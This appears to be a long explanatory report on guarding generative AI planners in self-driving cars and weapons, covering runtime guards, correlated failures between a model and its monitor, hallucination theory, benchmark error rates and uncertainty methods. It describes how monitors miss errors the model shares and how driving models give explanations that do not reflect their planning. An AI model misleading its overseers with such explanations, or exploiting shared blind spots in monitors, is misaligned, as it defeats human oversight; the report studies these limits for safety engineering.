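where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, d is 3.6 + 12 = 15.6 metres. The next step would leave the car 18.8 metres from the van, so the program allows it. The model keeps proposing to drive on, and the program allows two more steps, to 17.6 and then 16.4 metres. A fourth would leave 15.2 metres, which is too short. The program rejects it, the fallback controller brakes, and the car stops 0.8 metres behind the van. A real guard would add a larger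 margin.

An engineer can prove that the car will always be able to stop safely, whatever the model proposes. The car starts in a position from which it can stop safely, and the checking program allows a step only if the car can still do so afterwards. The proof does not depend on the model, so in principle a company could retrain the model every week without redoing the proof.

The proof depends on the program having accurate data on the van's position and the tyres' grip, and on the van not reversing. On ice, decelerating at 1 metre per second squared, the car would need 75.6 metres to stop, so a guard set for a dry road would brake far too late.

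### What manufacturers have built

Several companies pair a learned driving model with a more conventional system. In NVIDIA's (2025) published design for its Halos safety system, an end-to-end model proposes a plan, which reaches the car's controls only if it passes a set of "safety guardrails". If it fails, the car follows a fallback plan from a second, modular system. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a pairing of this kind, according to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, but it is a driver-assistance product and a person also watches the road. On its current product page, NVIDIA places its Alpamayo model in the end-to-end system and describes the other system as safety-certified.

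In June 2026 NVIDIA described its guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions" and listed automatic emergency braking and "world model perception" among them. Interpreting camera images normally requires a trained network, so "rule-based" probably describes the checks better than the perception they depend on.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a collision checker that runs alongside the main driving software. It uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether a planned path is safe, and it can intervene if not, according to the company's text in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). The checker is also partly learned, since its perception combines "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning", according to a Zoox job advertisement, *Software Engineer* (2026). Zoox has a numerical safety target for the whole vehicle, but The Next Web (2026) noted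 that it does not publish the figure its fleet currently achieves.

Two self-driving truck companies take a similar approach. Torc constrains a learned driving system with deterministic, rule-based guardrails. Aurora's engineers write the hard rules of the road, such as stopping at a red light, into the software as conditions that must always hold, and the system learns the rest from expert drivers. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, predicts that no supposedly end-to-end system will remain purely so, because its developers will have to patch rules onto its output (Urmson, 2024, *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*).

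These designs are evidence that companies find guards useful, but the public documents contain no proof that any guard works. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the research, found that most public work on end-to-end driving offers better test results rather than formal guarantees. It also recommends adding runtime mechanisms that constrain or monitor the learned planner.

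### Errors that mislead both

A guard can make dangerous failures much rarer if its misses are unrelated to the causes of the model's errors. For example, if the model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those errors, the car fails dangerously once in a million hours.

But some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Let β be the share of the model's errors whose cause also defeats the guard, such as a dirty lens or an object that neither system recognises. If the model's error rate is λ and the guard misses a share q of the remaining errors, then

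dangerous failure rate = λ[β + (1 − β)q]

With λ at one per 1,000 hours and q at 1 in 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on β:

| Share of errors that mislead both | Hours per dangerous failure | Miles at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 30 million |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 15 million |
| 1% | 91,000 | 2.7 million |
| 10% | 9,900 | 300,000 |

If a tenth of the model's errors also get past the guard because both share the same weakness, the car fails dangerously about once every 9,900 hours, roughly 100 times as often as simple multiplication suggests. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in its areas have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. The guarded car would fail dangerously nearly that often, although not every dangerous failure causes an injury. Making the guard better at catching the other errors would hardly help. If it missed only one in 10,000 of them, the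 interval between dangerous failures would still be just under 10,000 hours.

Measuring β takes as long as testing the whole car. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the guard misses no more than one error in 1,000, engineers need to see it catch about 3,000 real errors without missing any. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes three million hours, the same time needed to show directly that the car fails no more than once per million hours. Engineers can speed up part of the work by deliberately feeding the guard bad paths, but this checks its calculations without showing which hazards it fails to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that nobody can validate full independence, though they think engineers can justify modest confidence in it.

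These engineers want the guard to be simple because they can then multiply the two figures without assuming that the systems fail independently. Suppose they have examined a small guard thoroughly enough to be 99.9 per cent confident that it contains no faults. A faultless guard catches every error, even in the hardest scenes, and the worst case is that a faulty one catches none. The expected rate of dangerous failure is then at most the model's one error per 1,000 hours multiplied by the one-in-1,000 chance that the guard is faulty, or one per million hours, even if both systems tend to fail in the same scenes. But a guard counts as faultless here only if it also has correct information about its surroundings.

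That condition also determines whether a company can change the model freely. The main promise of a guard is that the safety case rests on the guard, so it stays valid however the model changes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used certification method violates the conditions for this. The stopping proof holds for every possible path, but a miss rate of one in 1,000 is based on one model's errors. A new model may make fewer errors but more of the kind that the guard misses. Zoox updates its safety case for the whole vehicle before every safety-relevant software release.

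### A guard that has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby divide guarded systems according to how the guard gets its information. They consider the guard assurable for a drone that must stay inside a set area, because conventional navigation and guidance systems can locate the drone and turn it back without any machine learning. But a self-driving car's guard needs the locations of pedestrians, and the software that finds them is usually a neural network. If the guard relies on the same detections as the planner and they miss a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits that person.

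In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object and eventually to a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used this information to check the car's path would have had no reliable prediction of her movement.

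Waymo's published design may have a weakness of this kind. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that one component of its foundation model, the "World Decoder", generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The company has not published how much the guard that checks these paths relies on those signals. If it relies on them heavily, one error in the decoder could both produce a bad path and help that path pass the check.

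Experiments can make it look easier to limit a generative model with checked components than it is in a real car. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) put a Simplex monitor around a vision-language-action model in a driving simulator. The fallback planner received a detailed map and the true positions of all other road users, which a real car never has.

A guard can avoid neural networks by using radar to detect any solid object ahead and braking when one is too close. Such guards are easier to verify but crude. Tests by the American Automobile Association, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, found that automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against side impacts at intersections. Crude guards also brake for obstacles that aren't there, and making them less sensitive means they miss more real ones. A guard that checks the path ten times a second makes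 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks would cause a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours.

A recent recall suggests that separate perception does not remove the problem. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles because it might not detect heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The collision checker may have triggered the hard braking as intended, or the main software may have reacted late, but the recall report does not establish which.

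### When stopping is not safe

A guard also needs something safe to switch to. On a city street, the safe option is usually to stop, but a car that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine creates a new danger. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. Pulling over can be worse than staying put. In 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over to the kerb.

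Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a drone can circle or fly home only if it has enough fuel and knows where it is. Guards for vehicles mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes also checking whether each command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission within its remaining budget. The equivalent for a drone would be to reject any step that leaves too little fuel to fly home, just as the car's guard rejects any step that leaves too little distance to stop.

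The safe action for a weapon depends on its task. A missile that has lost its target might destroy itself or turn towards empty ground, if any is within reach. For a weapon that attacks vehicles, holding fire usually protects bystanders. For a ship's defence against incoming missiles, holding fire may kill the crew, so neither firing nor waiting is a safe default. A language model that only proposes targets has an easier fallback, because the software can withhold the proposal and leave staff to choose targets themselves, provided they still have the time and skill.

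### Hard constraints by optimisation

Guards of this kind accept or reject what a model proposes, whereas the method in *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) can also correct it. The method uses operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. The paper quotes Cummings's warning that generative AI is too dangerous for safety-critical systems, but proposes having a model generate options and having optimisation software certify them against hard limits and repair any that break one.

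In the simplest repair, the software finds the permitted plan x closest to the model's proposal p:

minimise ‖x − p‖² subject to h_k(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint k

Suppose a model proposes to send 60 tonnes of fuel to one base and 50 to another, but the trucks can carry only 100 tonnes in total. The closest plan within that limit sends 55 and 45. The software enforces the limit every time, which no wording of the prompt could guarantee. Dai and colleagues would also log each repair, because frequent repairs suggest that the model no longer fits its surroundings. The system could then narrow what the model may do, switch to a cautious standard plan, or ask a person.

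The method enforces only the constraints that someone has written down. If the second base needs at least 50 tonnes to keep a hospital's generators running and nobody entered that requirement, the software will produce a plan that delivers 45 tonnes and certify it as correct.

To prepare for unusual conditions, Dai and colleagues would choose the decision θ that costs least in the worst case:

minimise over θ the maximum over P of E_P[C(θ, x)]

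Here C is the cost under conditions x, E_P is the average cost if conditions follow the probability distribution P, and P can be any distribution in a set the planners consider plausible. The method protects against an enemy who closes a road if the set includes closed roads, but it gives no guarantee about tactics the set leaves out.

They also favour generative models that confine randomness to the starting point and follow fixed equations from there, so that investigators can replay any output exactly. But they acknowledge that this determinism can spread a mistake faster if the constraints are wrong. Their paper presents a design and a research agenda, with no results from a weapon or a car.

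### Properties that no envelope captures

Dai and colleagues separate structural constraints, such as the capacity of a truck, from semantic ones, which concern the content of an output. Structural constraints are much easier to enforce, because a program can calculate whether a plan meets them. The same difference applies to driving and warfare.

| Property | What a guard would have to check | Does this need a learned model? |
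|---|---|---|
| A drone stays inside its area | Position against a stored boundary | No |
| A weapon fires only in an agreed period | The time | No |
| A car keeps to the speed limit | Wheel speed against a stored limit | No |
| A car keeps its distance | Range to every relevant object | Usually, to limit false alarms |
| A small gap is big enough for a lane change | What the other driver intends | Yes |
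| A building is a lawful target | Its use, military value and the civilian harm expected | Yes, and experts may still disagree |

Urmson gives the example of a lane change in which a car must squeeze into another driver's space. No simple set of rules gives the right answer, so Aurora leaves such decisions to a learned system. A checked component can still verify that the cars do not touch, which provides some protection when the learned system makes a poor decision.

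A targeting tool has much less of this protection. Under the law of armed conflict, a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to that advantage. An instrument cannot measure whether any of these conditions is met. For example, the location of the Iraqi baby milk factory was known, and the dispute was about what it made.

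A guard can check parts of such a decision. It can reject coordinates on a list of hospitals and other protected sites, and it can confirm that every intelligence report a language model cites exists, which would catch one common form of hallucination. But it would miss a hospital that isn't on the list, or a real report that the model has misread. Because a strike can pass all these checks and still hit the wrong building, the guard can't determine whether the strike is lawful. That judgment usually falls to a human reviewer, who can also make mistakes.

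### Making the task easier to guard

The first answer that defenders of guards give to the perception problem is to use sensors that fail in different ways. Waymo combines cameras with lidar, which measures shape precisely, and radar, which works through fog, dust and heavy rain. A radar-based guard might therefore detect a truck that smoke hides from the cameras. Different sensors can still fail for the same reason, as when a pedestrian is under a car and none of them can detect the person.

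Bloomfield and Rushby also propose layering the protections, as nuclear power stations do. One system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits while it continues to operate, and a third, which engineers have verified to the highest standard, shuts it down. A car could have a generative planner, a learned safety system with its own perception, and a simple emergency brake. If the planner classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the learned safety system can change lanes early, before the emergency brake has to react. The brake then intervenes rarely enough for passengers to tolerate it.

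The middle system makes the ride smoother, but the safety claim depends on the last one. In the example where a tenth of the errors mislead both the model and its guard, an emergency brake that stopped half of the remaining failures would lengthen the interval between failures from 9,900 to about 20,000 hours. The brake would have to stop 99 per cent of them to restore the rate of one failure per million hours, which seems unachievable for a device that does not help in side impacts.

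Narrowing the operating domain could help more. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a set of simple guards, each for one kind of situation, with a verified detector to choose between them. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs a guard that detects hazards further ahead and slows the car earlier. Operators can also change the task, for example by running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track. The bus then does not need to recognise pedestrians, and a navigation system and a speed limiter can provide most of the protection. But it can no longer go where other traffic goes, which was much of the reason for using a generative model.

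For weapons, the equivalent is to limit where and when they operate, as Boulanin recommends. A commander might confine a weapon to a patch of open sea for 20 minutes, after establishing that only enemy warships are there. A conventional guard can enforce both limits with a clock and a navigation system, although it needs protection against an enemy who jams or fakes satellite signals. Serious mistakes by the generative model then can't endanger anyone outside the patch, but they could still endanger a fishing boat that sails in after ten minutes. This method offers far less protection in a city, because civilians and fighters use the same streets.

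## Whether a generative model's errors can be predicted

Cummings would keep generative models out of weapons until researchers can predict hallucinations, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby design guards for errors that nobody foresees. Their disagreement depends partly on what "predict" means. An engineer might predict a model's average error rate, the conditions that raise it, or which particular output is wrong. An average rate helps a buyer choose between models. An operator who knows the risky conditions can avoid them. A warning about a single output lets a car slow down, or an analyst look again, before anyone is hurt. Researchers have made much more progress on predicting average error rates than on predicting which outputs are wrong.

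### Why models guess

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to give high probability to text that people have written. If p(x) is the probability it gives to a passage x, training minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training text. This average measures how closely the model matches the training text, not whether what it writes is true.

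*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an analysis largely from OpenAI, argues that this stage would produce errors even if every training sentence were true, partly because the data has gaps. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but an obscure person's may appear only in an obituary, and a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen from any pattern in the data. It can still produce a date. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

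Other errors arise because a model is badly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens rather than single letters. A related model trained to reason step by step spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but they cannot supply a fact missing from the data.

In the second stage, post-training, developers try to make the model useful and truthful, and they judge it largely by benchmarks. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

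They propose telling the model how confident it must be. If the target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a target of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At 90 per cent it costs 9. A defence ministry could set a high target for a tool that proposes strikes and a low one for a tool that suggests headings for a memo.

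Driving models have a similar problem with rare cases, because they learn largely by imitating recorded drives. Dai and colleagues argue that standard training rewards models for reproducing typical cases and suppresses the rare ones that careful planning should address. In training, a planner may see thousands of ordinary junctions for every fire engine reversing out of a side street.

### What the proofs establish

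Some critics cite mathematical proofs that hallucination is inevitable. The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues connects generating answers with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. They imagine a test in which half the examples are valid and half are random errors. A model's own probabilities can serve as the judge, by accepting any answer whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. If it misjudges a share m of the examples, then

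rate of generated errors ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies. A model that cannot distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore generate wrong ones.

For facts without any pattern, the researchers obtain a more specific limit, extending a result from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Let s be the share of the N training examples that concern a fact appearing only once. With at least 99 per cent probability,

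rate of generated errors ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20 per cent, N is a billion and each birthday has 364 wrong dates, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point. A well-calibrated model would then get at least 19 per cent of such birthdays wrong.

This is only a lower bound on the average error rate. It does not identify which birthdays the model will get wrong, and it sets no upper limit that a safety engineer could use. It also applies only to models before post-training, when they tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a table and outputs "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training can move a model in that direction, but the model then answers fewer questions.

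The definition of an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is anything the source documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" if it produced a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

The theorem may matter little for a car's path, because many paths are acceptable. If a quarter of the plausible paths through a junction are safe, V/E is one third. A planner that misjudges 15 per cent of the test paths then has an error floor of 30 − 33 per cent, which is below zero, so the theorem does not rule out a planner that always drives safely. Kalai and colleagues also cite theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Missing some valid outputs is a loss for a chatbot, but a car needs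 only one safe path at a time. The proofs explain why a raw language model invents things, but they do not establish that a driving or targeting system must exceed any particular error rate, or that nobody can predict its errors.

### Rates by task, format and freedom to decline

A model's hallucination rate depends on the task. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from 2024 on newly generated questions, so that the models could not have memorised them. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, together with a summarisation score the paper cites from a public leaderboard, cover almost the whole range from reliable to useless.

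| Task | GPT-4o's error rate |
|---|---|
| Summarising a news article | 1.5% |
| Describing invented businesses, events and products | 19% |
| Writing long answers on Wikipedia topics (share of claims without support) | 29% |
| Answering short questions from Wikipedia (share of attempted answers) | 45% |
| Describing invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines | 66% |

Error rates also depend on how readily a model declines to answer. On the short Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o declined 4 per cent of the time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model declined 57 per cent. Out of 100 questions, GPT-4o got about 53 right and 43 wrong, and Llama got about 32 right and 12 wrong. GPT-4o scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, but if each one cancels a right answer, Llama scores higher, by 20 points to 9. An update can change how often a model declines. From Llama 3.1 to a 3.3 model of the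 same size, the share of questions declined fell from 52 to 20 per cent, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 37 to 50 per cent.

Models have improved greatly since then. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that created it, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test appeared. On the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67.

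Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12 per cent wrong. The remaining 9 per cent are partial answers or refusals. When it fails to answer correctly, then, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. For one version of Google's Gemini 4, that share is only 4 per cent. An armed force choosing between them would need to know both how often each model answers correctly and how often it gives a wrong answer when it fails to.

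Longer and more specialised work produces more errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations that began with 950 questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Outside programming, an automated judge opened the sources each model cited and checked whether they supported its claims. About 30 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed when it could search the web, and about 60 per cent when it could not. Errors became more common later in a conversation, as models built on earlier mistakes. By contrast, Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had error rates of around 1 per cent on an older test of long answers about well-documented topics.

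Their measure is strict, because a true claim fails if its cited source does not support it. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 88 per cent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so the exact figures are uncertain. Bang and colleagues use a different definition, which does not count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it matches the training data. But an officer who receives the old location of a field hospital is still misinformed.

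*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) controlled the conditions more tightly by using small artificial worlds in which software can determine every correct answer. In the grid world, a character moves among rooms, doors and hazards, and the model answers questions about what it has observed. The table gives error rates for three models from the first half of 2026.

| Type of question | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
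|---|---|---|---|
| What is in view now | 0.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| What earlier observations contained | 5.9% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| What an action will cause | 25.3% | 20.1% | 47.4% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 5.9% | 9.3% |

The most important weakness for planning is in foreseeing the consequences of an action, and the overall rates do not show it. More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about consequences rose to 25.2 per cent with extended reasoning turned on.

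The way a scene was presented also made a large difference. When the researchers drew the scene with text characters instead of listing its objects, every model's accuracy on one kind of rotation question fell to nearly zero, although strong models were still almost perfect at detecting whether an object was present. The ability to decline when appropriate did not carry over between settings either. The best models rarely overclaimed in the grid world, but models struggled to decline when they had to interpret long records of computer commands. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence about performance on another, even when both seem to need the same skill.

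Generative models sometimes fail even easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try, and each solved at least one attempt in every family. But their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The models were able to solve these tasks but did not always do so. The failure rates are higher than for easy questions in general, because the researchers built the families around prompts that at least one of five leading models had already answered wrongly.

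### Spotting a wrong answer in advance

The simplest way to spot a likely error is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai would have revealed that it was guessing. But this check often misses a mistake that the model repeats. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95 per cent of the time, five samples will all give that answer 77 per cent of the time.

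Comparing answers word by word also raises false alarms, since "a school" and "a building used for teaching" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. If a share p_i of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Suppose an analyst's software asks a generative model ten times what a building is used for. If six answers mean a school, three a barracks and one a warehouse, the entropy H is 0.90. If all ten mean a barracks, H is 0, even if they are worded differently. When H is high, the software can send the answers to a person.

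In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the wrong one as more uncertain about 79 per cent of the time. A detector of that quality might catch 70 per cent of errors while also flagging 30 per cent of correct answers. If a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, staff would have to check 320 outputs, and the other 680 would still contain 15 errors, a rate of 2.2 per cent instead of 5. That reduction is useful, but the remaining error rate is far too high for a list of targets. The method also misses errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data were wrong.

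Sampling works less well for driving. A car that plans several times a second has little time for repeated runs, and different answers do not necessarily mean there is an error. If half the sampled paths pass a parked van on the left and half wait behind it, all of them may be safe.

Developers can instead train a model to estimate its own chance of being right, or train a second network to make the estimate from the model's internal activity. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that this activity contains information about whether the model's answers are right. They also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after the reinforcement learning used to make it more helpful.

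To be useful for picking out errors, a model's confidence estimates must differ between right and wrong answers, as well as being well calibrated. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who announces a 10 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

### A guarantee for the average case

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a guarantee. Suppose a drone's software estimates the probability that a vehicle is a tank, truck, bus or ambulance. Testers can use the method to produce a list of labels that includes the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time.

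They collect 99 images with known contents that developers did not use for training. For each image they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the correct label. A high score means a bad miss. They then sort the scores and find the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where n is the number of images, α is the permitted share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. From then on, the software lists every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. For a new image with tank at 0.55, truck at 0.30, bus at 0.10 and ambulance at 0.05, it lists tank and truck. Because the list has two entries, a person can take a closer look.

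The guarantee holds because the score of a new image from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90 per cent. This is true for any model, although a poor one will produce longer lists.

But the 90 per cent is an average over all such images. Suppose nine tenths of the calibration images show daylight and the rest show night. The lists might include the correct label 97 per cent of the time by day and only 27 per cent of the time at night, since

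0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%

Coverage falls to 62 per cent if the drone then flies half its missions at night, and to 27 per cent if it flies only at night. The guarantee no longer holds because of this distribution shift, even though the software has not changed.

A system that acts only on lists with a single label can still be wrong more often than the guarantee suggests. If 60 of 100 images receive one label and all ten misses fall among them, one in six of those apparently certain identifications is wrong, even though the 90 per cent guarantee holds across all 100. Stricter guarantees also need more data. With fewer than 999 independent calibration images, the rule can guarantee a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 only by listing every possible label.

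Testers can calibrate separately for night, snow or any other condition they have thought of, provided they have enough images of each. Other versions of the method adjust the threshold during use in response to observed mistakes. These versions suit cars better than weapons, because a car that predicts a pedestrian's position can measure the error two seconds later, whereas an armed force may never learn what was inside a building it destroyed.

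### Driving models that answer from habit

Uncertainty methods work only if the model's output depends on the scene in front of it. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a benchmark called DriveBench. They gave 12 vision-language models 20,498 questions about 19,200 driving images, with the images clean, degraded in various ways, or left out entirely. The models often gave plausible answers even without the image, by relying on hints in the question and general knowledge of roads.

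Weak scoring methods and unbalanced test questions had hidden this habit. If 90 per cent of the vehicles in a test are going straight ahead, a model that always answers "straight ahead" scores 90 per cent without using the image. When a vehicle swerves, the model will still answer "straight ahead" confidently, and will repeat that answer every time it is asked. A driving test should therefore include runs with the image removed or swapped. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not use the image.

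The models in DriveBench are now old, and newer ones read images better, but vision is still a weak point. In Kelly and colleagues' results from November 2026, visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. This gives a reason to doubt that a general vision-language model will come to perceive traffic dependably just by reasoning for longer. The results do not give an error rate for any car, because the pictures were general ones (one prompt asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them) and a self-driving car also has sensors and specially trained perception software.

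A conflict between a driving model's written explanation and its planned path could also warn of an error. If the explanation says "yield to the cyclist" but the path cuts across the cyclist, software could detect the conflict and reject the path. But the explanation and the path can agree even if the stated reasoning did not influence the path.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested how much written reasoning influences a driving model's planning by training models with and without different kinds of information. Removing the written reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route caused large drops. The models had apparently learned to plan mostly from the car's motion and route, and to produce the reasoning as a by-product. A sensible explanation from such a model is little evidence that its path is safe, and checking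 for mismatches between the explanation and the path will catch only some of the bad paths. The result applies to the models in that study, and the makers of other driving models would have to run the same test on theirs.

### Crisis advice under different wording

Military plans can't soon be checked against an outcome the way predictions of a pedestrian's position can, so researchers have measured consistency instead. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five language models what to do in a simulated crisis and let them answer in their own words. Earlier war-game studies of escalation had models choose from a fixed list of actions. The researchers compared the answers using a score for similarity of meaning, after checking that the score was not too sensitive to changes in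 phrasing alone.

All five models gave advice that differed in substance from one run to the next, and some recommended courses of action with almost nothing in common. The researchers then turned off random sampling and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than random sampling had. Two officers who describe the same crisis in different words could therefore receive different plans, even with sampling off.

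Inconsistent advice may still be sound, because a crisis can have several reasonable responses and experienced officers also disagree. A model that always recommended the same disastrous attack would get a perfect score for consistency. But if advice changes with militarily irrelevant details of wording, staff cannot treat it as a judgement about the crisis. The five models are at least two years old, and current ones may be more consistent, although the lapses that Kelly and colleagues found on much easier prompts suggest that the problem remains.

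Staff can use this weakness as a check by putting each question to the model in five wordings. If the answers range from a blockade to negotiations, the staff know not to rely on any of them. Agreement among the answers is less informative, for the same reason as with repeated sampling. An enemy may also feed a model misleading information, so error rates measured in tests without an opponent may be too low.

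### Where prediction works today

Errors are easiest to predict in narrow tasks with checkable answers and stable conditions, such as labelling vehicles in images from a known camera at a known range. Testers can measure error rates separately for day, night and rain, and set a threshold below which the software hands the decision to a person. Errors in summarising a document are also fairly predictable, because a second program can compare each claim with the original text, though that program can make mistakes too.

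Developers of self-driving cars can calibrate a planner's uncertainty for ordinary traffic within a fixed operational design domain, because they can measure how well it predicts the movements of other road users and every trip gives them new evidence. But they have few examples of the strange scenes that cause many serious failures, and good calibration on average is weak evidence that the planner is well calibrated in those scenes.

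Errors are hardest to predict in open-ended military advice. Crisis plans have no agreed right answer, so testers cannot calculate even an average error rate for them. Errors are slightly easier to predict for a model that ranks targets, because testers can check some of its factual claims.

Cummings's demand is therefore partly met. Researchers know several conditions that make errors more likely, including obscure facts, long conversations, questions about consequences and details in images, and operators can restrict a model's use accordingly. The remaining errors are rarer but still hard to foresee. In Liu and colleagues' grid world, GPT-5.5 made one error in 250 answers on the easiest kind of perception task, reporting what was in view. If a strike proposal depended on ten such readings and their errors were independent, about one proposal in 25 would contain a mistake. Current methods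 would flag some of those proposals and miss others.

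## Whether benchmarks and simulation can stand in for real conditions

Most published error rates for generative models come from tests in which nobody can get hurt. Developers have three main substitutes for real roads and real operations. With a question set, they compare a model's answers about fixed scenes with a key. In replay, they give a planner recordings of human drives and score the path it proposes at each moment. An interactive simulator carries out the planner's choices and feeds the results back to it. All three are cheap and safe, but a good score on any of them may not predict how well a model will perform in use.

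### What each test leaves out

A question set doesn't test whether a model would notice the moment that matters, as a driver or a staff officer must, because the question already points it out. The list of permitted answers can also distort the result. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a state should cooperate with an arms-control agreement or refuse. When the researchers repeated some of these questions with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on conditions.

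Engineers call replay open-loop testing because the planner's output never affects its next input. If the planner proposes a swerve, the recording still continues along the human driver's path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that replay therefore cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the planner can recover from them. Other road users do not react either, so a recorded car will not brake if the planner cuts in front of it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* adds that replay scores often penalise a valid path because the human took a different one.

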